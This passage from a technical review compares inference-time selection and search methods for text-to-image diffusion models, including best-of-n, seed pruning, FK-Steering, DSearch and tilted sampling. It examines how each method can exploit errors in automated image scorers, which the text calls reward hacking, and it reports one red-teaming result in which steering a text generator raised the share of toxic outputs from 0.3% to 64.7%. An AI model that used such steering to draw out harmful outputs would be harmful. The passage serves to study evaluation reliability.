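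The purpose of the study was to find out whether fine-tuned generators keep their lead when both they and the original model can draw many candidates. Wang and Ying express the lead at n candidates as

lead = ∫₀¹ ΔQ(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

Here u is an image's percentile by rating among all the images a model makes for a prompt. ΔQ(u) is the fine-tuned model's rating at that percentile minus the original model's, averaged over prompts. The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ is the density of the winner's percentile, which also gives the formula for KL. All percentiles count equally when there is one candidate, but the top 1% of images get 72% of the weight when there are 128.

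On GenEval 2, all four fine-tuned models scored higher than the original model at small n but lower at large n. For example, the public Flow-GRPO model averaged 0.24 with one candidate, while the original averaged 0.18. With 128 candidates, the averages were 0.67 and 0.69. Fine-tuning had improved typical images but slightly lowered the ratings of the best ones. In text rendering, however, the fine-tuned models' lead shrank but didn't disappear, and on a preference score it stayed about the same.

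The reversal depends on the top of the ranking, where rating errors matter most. The top 1% may contain the original model's best images, but also images that Qwen3-VL-8B badly overrates. To test this, Wang and Ying repeated the comparison with Qwen3.5-9B as the scorer and InternVL3.5-8B as the judge. The reversal remained, which makes the finding more credible. But the scorer and judge are both vision-language models that answer the same kind of questions, and Bhatnagar found through human checks that such judges often miss the same faults as a vision-language scorer.

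### Looks as n grows

None of these studies had people compare the looks of images chosen from different numbers of candidates. Besides Gemini's ratings, the closest evidence comes from Bhatnagar, who found no clear difference in LAION aesthetic score between unselected images and those the vision-language scorer chose from 16 candidates. That scorer scores images only on whether they match the prompt's content, so there is no obvious reason it would favour unattractive ones.

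A drop in visual quality is more plausible when the scorer doesn't penalize badly drawn objects and selects from hundreds of candidates. The examples from Kim and colleagues fit this description, but none of these studies measured the effect.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they define quality differently. FID penalises a lack of variety, which has no effect on whether a single image matches its prompt. On DrawBench, quality fell in an aspect that the chosen scorer didn't measure or gave little weight. But Bhatnagar's scorer and judges all assessed prompt match, so better scores were more likely to mean better results.

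The scorers also differ in how well they detect whether an image matches its prompt. In the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, BLIP-2 ranked a matching image above a mismatched one only 57% of the time on counting prompts and 61% on prompts with two objects. Because its scores contain so little information about the match, its other biases have more influence on which image is selected. This may be why the BLIP-2 examples show the clearest decline.

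Bhatnagar's tests may also have used too few candidates to show a fall. The tests on the full set of prompts stop at 32 candidates, but in the earlier example with fooling images, quality peaks at about 70 if one image in a thousand fools the scorer. The tests on hard prompts reach 128, but they are less likely to reveal a fall because most of the images are wrong anyway.

A judge that shares the scorer's errors can make a fall in quality look like a plateau. Bhatnagar reduced this risk by requiring a detector to pass each image as well. At 16 candidates, the two judges together still passed 11% of the selected images that people called wrong. No one measured whether this share grows with n. If it does, the true quality curve is flatter than the published one, or may even turn down.

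## How does pruning unfinished images change which candidates survive?

Plain best-of-n uses most of its compute to finish images that it then discards. Pruning scores a preview of each candidate partway through denoising and drops those with low scores, so the same compute can start more seeds. Like a larger n, this makes the pool more likely to contain both good images and badly overrated ones. Whether pruning widens the gap between score and quality therefore depends on how early in denoising the scorer's mistakes start to affect the previews' scores.

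### Progressive Seed Pruning

Guimarães and Perona call their version Progressive Seed Pruning. With Stable Diffusion XL at 64 steps and a compute multiplier of 4, it works like this:

1. Start eight seeds and run each for 16 steps, or 25% of denoising.
2. Score the eight previews against the prompt and keep the best four.
3. Run these four to step 32, score their new previews and keep the best two.
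4. Finish both images and deliver the one with the higher score.

The total is 8 × 16 + 4 × 16 + 2 × 32 = 256 steps. Best-of-4 also takes 256 steps, at 64 per complete image, but it uses only four seeds.

The sampler is deterministic and dropping a candidate doesn't affect the others, so Guimarães and Perona stored the preview scores of 32 seeds per prompt and replayed many pruning schedules without generating new images. They tried schedules with up to four cuts that used no more compute than best-of-4. The best schedules were hardly better than the default. They tended to keep three candidates past the halfway point and drop one near the end.

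The default schedule resembles successive halving, a method for finding the best of many uncertain options on a fixed budget. It tries every option briefly, discards the worse half, spends more on each of the others, and repeats. Guimarães and Perona point out that repeated halving can start with any number of seeds at a compute multiplier of about 2 per finalist, but this requires very early cuts. A cut from two candidates to one at 50% of denoising adds half an image's worth of compute. A cut from four to two must come at 12.5% to add only a quarter of an image, and a cut from eight to four must come at about 3% to add only an eighth. In a 64-step run, 3% is after two steps, when the preview contains very little. The default schedule therefore has only two cuts.

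Decoding and scoring the previews adds a little running time. With Stable Diffusion XL, a prompt took 13.7 seconds with pruning, compared with 12.5 for best-of-4 and 23.9 for best-of-8.

### How often the top scorer survives

The main risk of pruning is dropping the seed whose finished image would have scored highest. Guimarães and Perona measured this separately for each cut. The eventual top scorer survived about 80% of the time when they pruned eight candidates to four at 25% of denoising, and about 90% of the time when they pruned four to two at 50%. Choosing at random would keep it 50% of the time at either cut.

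If the two rates multiply, the top scorer among eight seeds survives both cuts about 72% of the time. This figure is rough because the second cut acts on candidates that already passed the first. Best-of-4 has a 50% chance of including the top scorer of the same eight seeds, so pruning keeps it more often for the same compute.

Pruning the top-scoring seed matters little when a surviving seed scores almost as high. Guimarães and Perona therefore report the regret, which is the final score of the best seed minus that of the best surviving seed. The regret was close to 0.01 ImageReward points at each cut, except with Stable Diffusion v1.5, the weakest generator. Since the first cut removed the top-scoring seed about 20% of the time, the average regret in those cases was about 0.05 points. For comparison, best-of-4 raised the average ImageReward score of Stable Diffusion XL from 0.43 to 1.10.

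Regret here is a difference in score, not in true quality. If pruning drops a seed that ImageReward would have overrated, regret goes up even though the user may get a better image. If regret were zero, pruning would always deliver an image with the same score as the best-of-8 winner, even when that image wins because of the scorer's errors. In the earlier normal model with s = 1, going from four candidates to eight raises expected quality from 0.73 to 1.01, and the overstatement rises by the same amount. Low regret therefore means that pruning reproduces a larger best-of-n search with less compute, including that search's larger overstatement.

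The larger pool seems to have improved prompt match slightly. On all three generators, people judged that images from pruning matched their prompts one to three percentage points more often than images from best-of-4. Each figure comes from one image for each of 553 prompts, so the difference on any single generator could be due to chance.

### Flaws that show early and flaws that show late

Pruning can either reduce or increase the damage from a scorer's errors. Suppose 5% of finished images have a certain flaw. Once the flaw shows in a candidate's preview, the scorer rates that candidate above every unflawed one. Until then, the flaw doesn't affect the score. As before, the numbers are only illustrative.

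The user receives a flawed image whenever at least one of the candidates left at that point will turn out flawed. If m candidates are left, the probability of this is 1 − 0.95ᵐ.

| When the flaw starts to raise the score | Candidates still competing | Chance that the user receives a flawed image |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning, before the first cut | 8 | 33.7% |
| Pruning, between the two cuts | 4 | 18.5% |
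| Pruning, after the second cut | 2 | 9.75% |
| Best-of-4, at any time | 4 | 18.5% |

If the flaw shows only in late detail, neither cut can favour it, so each of the two finalists has the ordinary 5% chance of being flawed. Pruning then roughly halves the exposure compared with best-of-4. If the flaw already raises the score at the first cut, the scorer can select it from all eight seeds, and the exposure can be as high as 33.7%, the same as with best-of-8. It is lower if the flaw raises the score only slightly or doesn't always show in the preview, because a flawed image may then not survive both cuts.

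The late case has a drawback when the scorer is right about late detail. If it correctly rates well-drawn hands higher, but hands become clear only near the end, only two images are left to choose from by then. In the normal model, choosing the better of two improves such a trait by 0.56 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.03 for the best of four. Guimarães and Perona acknowledge this limit and expect smaller gains for aesthetic quality than for prompt match. They also found that, at most stages, HPSv2's preview scores predicted its final scores less well than ImageReward's did. This may be because HPSv2 gives more weight to looks, which depend partly on late detail.

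To distinguish the two cases, researchers need human judgments of the images that pruning throws away. They could finish all eight seeds for each prompt, ask people to mark flawed images, and use the stored preview scores to work out which seeds would have survived each cut. If a flaw doesn't affect the previews, it should be equally common among the eight starting seeds, the four survivors and the two finalists. If the scorer already rewards it, it should become more common with each cut. Replaying best-of-4 and best-of-8 on the same seeds would show how often each method delivers a flawed image.

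Guimarães and Perona already had the preview scores for such a test, but people judged only the images that each method delivered. Labelling all eight images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts would mean labelling 4,424 images, about half of the 8,295 that people judged in the study. The labels would have to cover appearance as well as prompt match, because the flaws that appear late are probably mostly in how the image is drawn.

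### What is already decided in the first steps

There is good evidence that the first few steps largely determine whether an image matches its prompt. In *Keystone*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) replaced the random noise at a single step and checked whether the verdict on the finished image changed. The verdict changed far more often when they replaced the noise at one of the first two steps than at one of steps 4 to 7.

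Bhatnagar found a similar pattern by switching generators partway through. The test used 33 prompts on which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did much better after fine-tuning on GenEval's reward. When the fine-tuned model ran the first 8 of 40 steps and the original finished the image, 89% of the improvement remained. In the reverse order, only 30% remained.

Content errors therefore plausibly belong to the early case. A banana in an image that should have none, or an object on the wrong side, is part of the coarse structure. If the scorer rewards that structure in the preview, pruning lets it select for the same mistake across twice as many seeds. Distorted tennis rackets and duplicated limbs seem more likely to belong to the late case. This is only an inference, because a feature can be settled at an early step and still be too blurred for the scorer to detect.

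What a preview reveals also depends on the scorer. The Keystone scorer is a vision-language model that answers separate questions about the objects, counts and positions in the prompt. On counting and two-object prompts, it ranked previews from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium better than VQAScore, ImageReward and HPSv2.1 did at every step tested. From step 12 on, it ranked previews better than the other scorers ranked the finished images. A poor scorer can therefore be a bigger problem than a blurred preview when judging how well an image matches its prompt.

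### Cutting once, tested on prompt match

Bhatnagar tested a simpler form of pruning called early exit, which runs 16 candidates to a fixed step, scores their previews and finishes only the few with the highest scores. As in the main experiment, the scorer was InternVL3.5-8B, and an image counted as correct only if both automatic judges passed it. The table shows the results on the 398 test prompts, with running time in brackets as a share of full best-of-16's. Full best-of-16 was correct for 58.8% of prompts.

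| Previews scored after | Finish the best 1 | Finish the best 2 | Finish the best 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 40 steps | 47.0% (22%) | 51.4% (28%) | 54.2% (39%) |
| 8 steps | 51.5% (31%) | 54.3% (36%) | 56.3% (46%) |
| 12 steps | 55.9% (40%) | 57.2% (44%) | 57.9% (53%) |
| 16 steps | 57.1% (49%) | 59.0% (53%) | 59.0% (60%) |

Before the test, Bhatnagar used a written rule to choose the setting that needed the least compute while losing no more than 2 points on 87 development prompts. That setting made its cut after 8 steps and kept a single finalist. It lost only 1.2 points on the development prompts but 7.2 on the test prompts. The development set was probably too small, since each prompt in it counts for more than a point.

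Cutting after 16 steps and finishing two images matched full best-of-16 in 53% of the running time. Bhatnagar chose this setting after seeing the test results, so it may do slightly worse on new prompts. But accuracy rises fairly smoothly as the cut comes later and more images are finished, which makes a lucky result less likely.

Finishing more images helps most when pruning happens early. Finishing four images instead of one added 7.2 points when pruning came after 4 steps, but only 1.9 points when it came after 16. Scoring the finished images can correct a mistake made on a blurred preview, but only if more than one image is finished, because otherwise the preview scores have already determined which image is kept.

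Bhatnagar also used early exit to search a larger pool. The system started 32 seeds, scored their previews after 16 steps and finished the best four, using about as much compute as 15 complete images. It was correct for 60.6% of prompts, 1.8 points more than best-of-16. Full best-of-32 reached 60.3% with roughly twice the compute, so pruning the pool did not reduce accuracy. On prompts that ask for a position, where the original model draws few correct images, the search reached 44.3%, compared with 78.0% for a single image from the fine-tuned model.

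These results show that pruning moderately late can cut running time by about half without reducing the share of images that match the prompt. They don't show whether it also keeps more images that are badly drawn, because they cover only prompt match.

### Training a scorer on unfinished images

Ordinary scorers were trained on finished images, so they may rank blurred previews poorly. *TTSnap* (Yu, Song et al., 2025) addressed this by retraining ImageReward, PickScore and HPS on previews. The researchers generated eight FLUX.1-dev images for each of 5,000 prompts and kept the preview from each of the 20 denoising steps. Each scorer then learned to predict, from the preview alone, the score its original version gave the finished image. Training started with the fairly clear previews at step 15 and moved back one step at a time to step 1. The researchers saved a separate version of the scorer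 for each step.

In a test on 200 new prompts with 80 images each, all three retrained scorers ranked early previews in an order closer to that of the finished images than the original scorers did.

The general pruning schedule keeps 40% of the candidates after step 5, half of those after step 7 and 60% of the rest after step 12. Each starting seed then takes an average of 7.8 steps instead of 20, so the same number of steps covers about 2.6 times as many seeds. In tests with PickScore, three cuts gave the best results, because each further cut requires more scoring and adds another chance to lose a good candidate.

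The next table gives average scores at the largest budget tested, which is enough to generate about 20 complete FLUX.1-dev images. In each column, the same type of scorer both selects the images and scores them.

| | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.905 | 0.2139 | 0.2803 |
| Best-of-n | 1.501 | 0.2234 | 0.2934 |
| Pruning with the original scorer | 1.525 | 0.2238 | 0.2939 |
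| Pruning with the retrained scorer | 1.566 | 0.2248 | 0.2952 |

Retraining makes pruning better at finding high-scoring images. Yu, Song and colleagues summarise the advantage over best-of-n as 14.6% to 16.6%, but this measures how much faster the score rises over a range of budgets, not how much better the images are.

Higher scores also don't show that the images improved. The retrained scorer learns to predict the score the original would give, including its errors. If the original overrates a certain kind of finished image, the retrained scorer learns to keep previews that are likely to become that kind of image. In the example above, this could turn a late flaw into an early one and raise the exposure from 9.75% towards 33.7%, if the flaw can be predicted from the preview.

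Yu, Song and colleagues recognise the risk of reward hacking and argue that limiting the number of candidates or combining several scorers controls it. Combining scorers may well help, but their table can't show this because it evaluates the combined selection only with the three scorers used to make it.

Other researchers use the generator's internal signals instead of a preview. Guo, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, present Probe-Select, a small network that predicts the final score from the generator's activations early in denoising. For each generator, they trained it on 500,000 images, five for each of 100,000 captions, with eight automatic scores per image, including CLIPScore, PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) describes a similar network that uses cross-attention maps, which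 record how strongly each part of the image responds to each word in the prompt. It predicts the score after 5 of 25 steps, and the version used for choosing seeds was trained on ImageReward scores.

Both methods avoid having to decode and score previews. But like the retrained scorers, they learn from the output of existing scorers, so as they get better at predicting the scores, they also reproduce the errors in those scores more closely.

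### Early checks can add errors of their own

A check on unfinished images can also make mistakes that the final scorer would not. Yu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing*, with a system that edits pictures according to instructions. After 6 of 28 steps, the system compares the latent preview with the original picture and marks the regions that are changing. A vision-language model then uses the marked regions to score whether the edit is happening in the right place.

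Sometimes no region was changing, which meant the edit was likely to fail. The vision-language model could still give such a candidate a high score, so a seed that would leave the picture almost untouched could survive pruning. The researchers call this reward hacking and fixed it by setting the score to zero when no region is marked. They also keep several candidates, finish them all and have a vision-language model compare the results, so an image that passed the early check by mistake can still be rejected.

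CFG-Rejection, from *Diffusion Sampling Path Tells More* (Wang, Tang and Chang, 2025), drops unfinished candidates without using a learned scorer. Many generators make two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerate the difference to follow the prompt more closely. CFG-Rejection adds up these differences over the early steps and uses the total to decide which candidates to drop. The total correlates with how densely the generator's outputs cluster around the finished image.

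Errors in ImageReward or PickScore can't help a candidate survive this cut. But the total is still only a proxy for quality. If it favours images from the densest part of the generator's output, pruning may keep typical images over unusual ones and reduce variety. And if an ordinary scorer chooses among the survivors, its errors can still determine which image the user gets.

### Cheap drafts and running time

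Flash-BoN, the method that Rawal and colleagues propose, uses less computation on each draft image so that it can generate more of them. Besides stopping early, it skips some of the network's layers and estimates the output of others from previous steps. The researchers searched for a good combination of these shortcuts once per generator, using 120 prompts, and aimed for drafts that were fast to generate but still resembled the full-quality images. With a random combination, the drafts were so poor that the method did worse than plain best-of-n.

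A vision-language model scores each draft from 1 to 10. These scores are too coarse to pick a winner: more than 80% of prompts had a tie for the highest score, and about 30% had at least 20 drafts sharing it. Flash-BoN keeps the better half and has the model compare pairs of drafts with similar ratings. It then halves the pool again and compares every remaining pair. For 64 drafts, this takes 64 individual scores and 168 comparisons, while comparing all possible pairs would take 2,016. The generator then finishes the winning draft at full quality.

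Rawal and colleagues compared methods by total running time, including scoring, up to 300 seconds per prompt. With the smallest of their three generators, a search method that repeatedly scores and branches unfinished images did slightly better than best-of-n when both used the same large number of network evaluations, but worse when both had the same running time. This suggests that frequent checks with a slow scorer can take enough time to erase the search method's advantage. The concern applies less to Progressive Seed Pruning, which they did not test, because it makes only two cuts and uses a fast scorer.

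Flash-BoN scored higher than best-of-n with all three generators on GenEval, which measures only how well an image matches its prompt. Averaged over the time budget, the scores were 0.45 against 0.43 with the small version of Wan 2.1, 0.49 against 0.42 with the large version, and 0.47 against 0.42 with FLUX.1-dev. GenEval scores images with an object detector rather than the kind of vision-language model that chose the drafts, so shared errors are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

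On another benchmark, GenAI-Bench, the gains were largest for prompts about spatial relations, comparisons and parts of objects, where errors are often in the layout, which a rough draft can show. They were smaller for counting and for attributes such as colour, which are harder to judge from a draft.

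## Do resampling and tree search exploit the scorer more than independent selection does?

Pruning drops some candidates early but doesn't alter the others. Resampling and tree search intervene more, using preview scores to decide which unfinished images to copy and continue. In tests at equal compute, the tree-search method DSearch produced images that scored higher than those from best-of-4 but matched their prompts less often. Other methods of this kind did about as well as best-of-4, so intervening during denoising doesn't always widen the gap between score and quality.

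### How the methods work

Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, present a resampling method called FK-Steering. With their settings for images, it works like this:

1. Start four candidates, using a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step.
2. After 20% of denoising, score the four previews with ImageReward and give each candidate a weight.
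3. Draw four times from these candidates, with probabilities proportional to their weights. The same candidate can come up more than once, and one with a low weight usually disappears.
4. Continue each copy with its own fresh noise, and resample again at 40%, 60% and 80%.
5. Deliver the finished image with the highest score.

The weight of a candidate is

exp(λ · highest preview score so far)

with λ = 10, which makes the selection harsh. Suppose three candidates have equal scores and the fourth leads by 0.2 ImageReward points. The leader gets 7.4 times the weight of each of the others, and all four copies come from it 26% of the time. With a lead of 0.5 points, this happens 92% of the time. Because the weight depends on the highest score so far, an overrated early preview continues to help its copies even if their later previews score worse.

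The breadth-first search that Guimarães and Perona tested is FK-Steering with two changes. Selection is gentler at first, when previews are unreliable, and harsher later. Copies are also assigned in closer proportion to the weights. A candidate with half of the total weight gets two of the four copies, whereas in FK-Steering it could get any number from none to four.

DSearch keeps a small set of unfinished images, called a beam. It tries several continuations of each one, scores their previews and keeps the best. As denoising proceeds, it narrows the beam and tries more continuations per image. Guimarães and Perona set both the beam size and the number of continuations per image to two, and ran the search at every step.

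Zero-order search, from Ma and colleagues, changes only the starting noise. It makes a few slightly different versions of the current noise, generates a finished image from each, and moves to the version whose image scores highest. It then repeats these steps from that version.

### How repeated selection can amplify an error

Best-of-4 delivers any given image at most four times as often as the generator alone would. Resampling can exceed this limit because it selects, adds new randomness and selects again.

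Suppose a flaw develops in three stages, each with a 10% chance of happening, and the scorer strongly favours candidates that have completed more stages. The generator produces the complete flaw in 0.1% of images, and best-of-4 selects an image with it 0.4% of the time. Suppose instead that the system selects the highest-scoring candidate after each stage and continues from four copies of it. The chance that at least one of the four completes the next stage is 34%, so the final image has the complete flaw about 4% of the time (0.34³), ten times as often as with best-of-4. If the scorer is right to favour the feature, the same process makes rare good images more common.

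Singhal and colleagues show how strong this effect can be with a text generator. They used a toxicity classifier as the scorer to test whether steering could expose rare harmful outputs. Only 0.3% of the generator's ordinary outputs were toxic, but FK-Steering with eight candidates raised the share to 64.7%. At a rate of 0.3%, a set of eight independent outputs would include a toxic one only about 2.4% of the time.

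FK-Steering and DSearch don't alter the generator's steps, so in principle the same noisy sampler could have produced any image they return. But they can make very rare images common, which matters if the scorer greatly overrates some of those images. In *Iterative Inference-time Scaling with Adaptive Frequency Steering for Image Super-Resolution*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about methods that sharpen low-resolution pictures. They argue that choosing unfinished candidates by score alone biases the results towards the scorer, and that a single poor choice can ruin the rest of the process.

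### A comparison at equal compute

Guimarães and Perona compared these methods, all guided by ImageReward, on GenEval's 553 prompts with a compute multiplier of 4. The automatic scores are averages over three runs, while the human results cover one image per prompt. Three people judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the last column gives the share of images that a majority judged to match.

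| Generator | Method | ImageReward | HPSv2 | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Single image | −0.159 | 0.257 | 0.434 | 0.431 |
| | Best-of-4 | 0.655 | 0.273 | 0.542 | 0.594 |
| | FK-Steering | 0.640 | 0.261 | 0.531 | 0.569 |
| | DSearch | 0.783 | 0.275 | 0.506 | 0.514 |
| | Breadth-first search | 0.820 | 0.263 | 0.564 | – |
| | Pruning | 0.827 | 0.278 | 0.574 | 0.624 |
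| Stable Diffusion XL | Single image | 0.431 | 0.275 | 0.529 | 0.531 |
| | Best-of-4 | 1.098 | 0.290 | 0.629 | 0.682 |
| | FK-Steering | 1.189 | 0.284 | 0.627 | 0.676 |
| | DSearch | 1.186 | 0.301 | 0.589 | 0.649 |
| | Breadth-first search | 1.247 | 0.285 | 0.636 | – |
| | Pruning | 1.224 | 0.294 | 0.645 | 0.713 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Single image | 1.045 | 0.297 | 0.713 | 0.787 |
| | Best-of-4 | 1.336 | 0.304 | 0.747 | 0.831 |
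| | FK-Steering | 1.294 | 0.284 | 0.742 | 0.837 |
| | DSearch | 1.144 | 0.297 | 0.704 | 0.824 |
| | Breadth-first search | 1.343 | 0.285 | 0.747 | – |
| | Pruning | 1.380 | 0.306 | 0.747 | 0.841 |

DSearch on Stable Diffusion v1.5 is the clearest case of a higher score with a worse match to the prompt. Its images scored 0.13 points higher than those from best-of-4, but people judged 8 percentage points fewer of them correct. DSearch's images still matched their prompts more often than single images did. On Stable Diffusion XL, DSearch again scored higher than best-of-4 but matched prompts less often. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, both its score and its match were lower than best-of-4's, which suggests that the search worked poorly there, not that it exploited the scorer.

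When HPSv2 guided the selection, DSearch again scored higher than best-of-4 on HPSv2 but lower on GenEval with both older generators. With Stable Diffusion XL, DSearch scored 0.311 on HPSv2 and 0.580 on GenEval, while best-of-4 scored 0.298 and 0.617. With Stable Diffusion v1.5, DSearch scored 0.293 on HPSv2 and 0.505 on GenEval, while best-of-4 scored 0.282 and 0.525.

Breadth-first search is a counterexample. Compared with best-of-4, it raised both the ImageReward and GenEval scores on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and XL. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it raised the ImageReward score slightly and left the GenEval score unchanged.

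Many of these differences are too small to interpret. With 553 images per method, two human results need to differ by roughly five or six points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Of the six human comparisons between best-of-4 and either FK-Steering or DSearch, only DSearch's 8-point loss is that large. GenEval differences need to be only about three points, because each score is averaged over three runs. DSearch scored 3.6 to 4.3 points below best-of-4 on all three generators, while breadth-first search scored at most 2.2 points above it.

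Intervening more often may do more harm. Guimarães and Perona also tested SVDD, which continues only the highest-scoring of several versions at each step, and noise trajectory search, which tries small changes to the noise at each step. These two methods and DSearch had the three lowest GenEval scores among the search methods on every generator. But exploitation of the scorer can't explain most of the results for SVDD and noise trajectory search, because they also scored lower than best-of-4 on ImageReward in five of six cases. Another possible explanation is that copying soon leaves only descendants of one or two seeds, when much of the layout is already fixed, so the remaining compute goes into variations on that layout.

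DSearch may also have traded prompt match for better looks, since ImageReward and HPSv2 reward both. When guided by ImageReward, it had higher HPSv2 scores than best-of-4 on the two older generators. Guimarães and Perona also asked annotators whether each image was of good quality, with well-formed objects. They asked this only to keep image quality from influencing the judgements of prompt match, and they did not report the answers.

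### Is pruning less open to reward hacking?

Guimarães and Perona conclude that pruning is less susceptible to reward hacking because it only selects seeds and doesn't interfere with sampling afterwards. They base this on Stable Diffusion XL, where breadth-first search had a higher ImageReward score than pruning (1.247 against 1.224) but a lower GenEval score (0.636 against 0.645).

This is weak evidence because the difference in GenEval is less than one point and nobody judged the breadth-first images by eye. On the other two generators, breadth-first search had a lower ImageReward score than pruning, so a lower or equal GenEval score there doesn't suggest hacking.

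The comparison with DSearch supports the claim better, but only when HPSv2 is the guide. With ImageReward, pruning beat DSearch on both score and match, so it was the better search method. With HPSv2, DSearch scored higher than pruning but did worse on GenEval. On Stable Diffusion XL, it scored 0.311 against 0.304 and was 4.5 points behind on GenEval. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, it scored 0.293 against 0.288 and was 3.6 points behind.

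The methods also used different samplers. Best-of-4 and pruning used deterministic ones, while resampling and tree search needed fresh noise so that copies of the same image would develop differently. Guimarães and Perona's main comparison did not use the noisier sampler for single images or best-of-4, so their table can't separate the effect of the noise from the effect of the selection.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the generator's built-in noisy mode gave poor results, so the experiments instead added a small amount of noise after each deterministic step. This was about 10% of the current noise level, the largest amount tested that didn't lower the ImageReward score of ordinary images. Keeping the noise this low makes serious damage to the images less likely, but copies of an image stay similar, which leaves less to choose from. That may be why resampling and tree search gained so little on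 this generator.

Singhal and colleagues' results suggest that the noise does little harm to prompt match on the older generators. They describe one noisy sampler for the original models, so best-of-4 and FK-Steering appear to have used the same one. Single images reached GenEval scores of 0.448 with Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 0.557 with XL, slightly higher than the deterministic results in the table above, although these images were generated with 100 steps instead of 64.

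In their tests, FK-Steering beat best-of-4 on GenEval with all four generators, by 0.3 to 2.2 points. Guimarães and Perona found it 0.2 to 1.1 points behind with their three generators. The differences are small and in opposite directions, so the two methods are probably about equal at matching the prompt.

The effect on how images look is less certain. In the table, FK-Steering and breadth-first search have lower HPSv2 scores than best-of-4 on every generator, and lower scores than a single image on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Noise alone doesn't explain this, because DSearch used the same noise settings and had higher HPSv2 scores. But in tests by Singhal and colleagues, FK-Steering had a higher HPS score than best-of-4 on three of four generators.

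### Aiming for a distribution instead of the maximum

A method that intervenes during sampling doesn't have to pursue the highest score. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models Without Reward Over-Optimization*, try to sample from a reward-tilted distribution, which favours high scores but stays close to what the generator normally produces. It is the distribution that maximises

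average score − α · KL

where α sets the penalty for moving away from the generator's own distribution. The solution is

tilted probability of x ∝ generator's probability of x · exp(r(x)/α)

How strongly tilting favors high-scoring images depends on α. Suppose a generator draws ordinary images 99% of the time and an overrated kind 1% of the time, and the overrated kind scores one point higher. With α = 1, tilting raises the share of overrated images from 1% to 2.7%, while best-of-4 raises it to 3.9%. With α = 0.1, tilting raises it to 99.6%, and best-of-n would need more than 500 candidates to match that.

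FK-Steering has the same kind of target in theory, with λ in place of 1/α, so its usual λ of 10 corresponds to the second case. It also returns the highest-scoring finished image rather than a random one. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) set λ for its resampling baseline according to the goal, using λ = 1 in experiments on sampling from the tilted distribution and λ = 10 in experiments on finding high-scoring images.

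Tilting doesn't correct the scorer's errors either. In the earlier normal model, an image's expected quality depends only on its score, so tilting and best-of-n give the same average quality when they reach the same average score. The advantage of a tilted target is that a well-chosen α can limit how far the system pushes the score.

Kim, Kim and Park's method, Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS), nudges each unfinished candidate in a direction that should raise the score, which requires a scorer whose gradient can be computed. It then resamples the candidates using weights that depend on each candidate's predicted score and on how likely the original generator was to take the same step. DAS also uses tempering, so the score has almost no influence at first and gains influence as the previews become clearer.

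They tested DAS on Stable Diffusion v1.5, with the LAION aesthetic predictor or PickScore as the target. They also scored the images with HPSv2 and ImageReward, which were not targets, and measured variety in two ways. DAS's target scores were similar to or higher than those of fine-tuned generators, and its images were more varied and scored higher on HPSv2 and ImageReward.

In a further experiment, each method could query the aesthetic predictor only 1,024 times and had to learn a substitute scorer from the results. One version of DAS reached an aesthetic score of 6.77 and an ImageReward score of 1.25. The corresponding fine-tuning method, SEIKO, reached a slightly higher aesthetic score of 6.88, but its ImageReward score was −0.31.

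These results show that steering can exploit a scorer less than fine-tuning does. They provide less evidence about best-of-n because the main comparisons leave it out. Other learned scorers, rather than people, judged the images.

The tempering test is more relevant here. Without tempering, resampling raised the aesthetic score but led to low ImageReward scores, even with 32 candidates. With it, four or eight candidates were enough for high scores on both. Relying too heavily on early previews therefore seems to be one way resampling goes wrong, and the gentler start of breadth-first search may help by reducing that reliance.

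Using gradients adds a risk that FK-Steering and DSearch avoid. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) argues that methods working directly on pixels or latents, whether they sample from the tilted distribution or search for its maximum, can get high scores from noise patterns that mean nothing to a person. The risk seems greatest when a method can use a gradient to find exactly which small changes raise the score.

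### Does searching near the best noise resist overfitting?

Ma and colleagues argue that independent selection is more prone to overfitting than zero-order search. Independent selection draws from the whole space of possible noises, so it can quickly find images that suit the scorer's biases. Zero-order search makes only small changes to the noise at each step, which should slow this down. They make the same argument for search over paths, which adds noise back to unfinished images, denoises several versions of each and keeps the best.

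All three methods used FLUX.1-dev on DrawBench with the same compute, enough for 96 images per prompt. The table shows the score that guided the selection and Gemini's overall rating, which was 84.29 without selection. The combined scorer only ranks images, so it has no score of its own to report.

| Scorer | Own score, independent | Own score, zero-order | Own score, paths | Gemini, independent | Gemini, zero-order | Gemini, paths |
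|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 6.33 | 6.31 | 86.04 | 85.90 | 85.86 |
| CLIPScore | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 86.15 | 85.48 | 85.45 |
| ImageReward | 1.58 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 87.09 | 86.22 | 86.33 |
| Combined | – | – | – | 88.18 | 87.25 | 86.84 |

Independent selection had the highest Gemini rating with every scorer, and the highest score wherever scores could be compared. The local methods raised the scores less, but their images were no better. With ImageReward, independent selection gained 4.6 Gemini points for each point of score, compared with 3.6 for zero-order search and 3.9 for search over paths.

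One trade-off slightly supports the argument. Selecting by CLIPScore lowered the aesthetic score by 0.11 with independent selection and by 0.07 with zero-order search. The local methods also preserved more variety in the ImageNet tests described earlier. But small steps don't guarantee that the search stays near its starting point. With two versions per round, this budget allows about 48 rounds, enough for small changes to add up.

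### Tree search on a different kind of generator

Riise and colleagues found that tree search can raise the score more than independent selection does without lowering other scorers' scores. At each of Infinity-2B's 13 stages, their beam search tries several continuations of each partial image, finishes all of them, and keeps the partial images that led to the highest scores.

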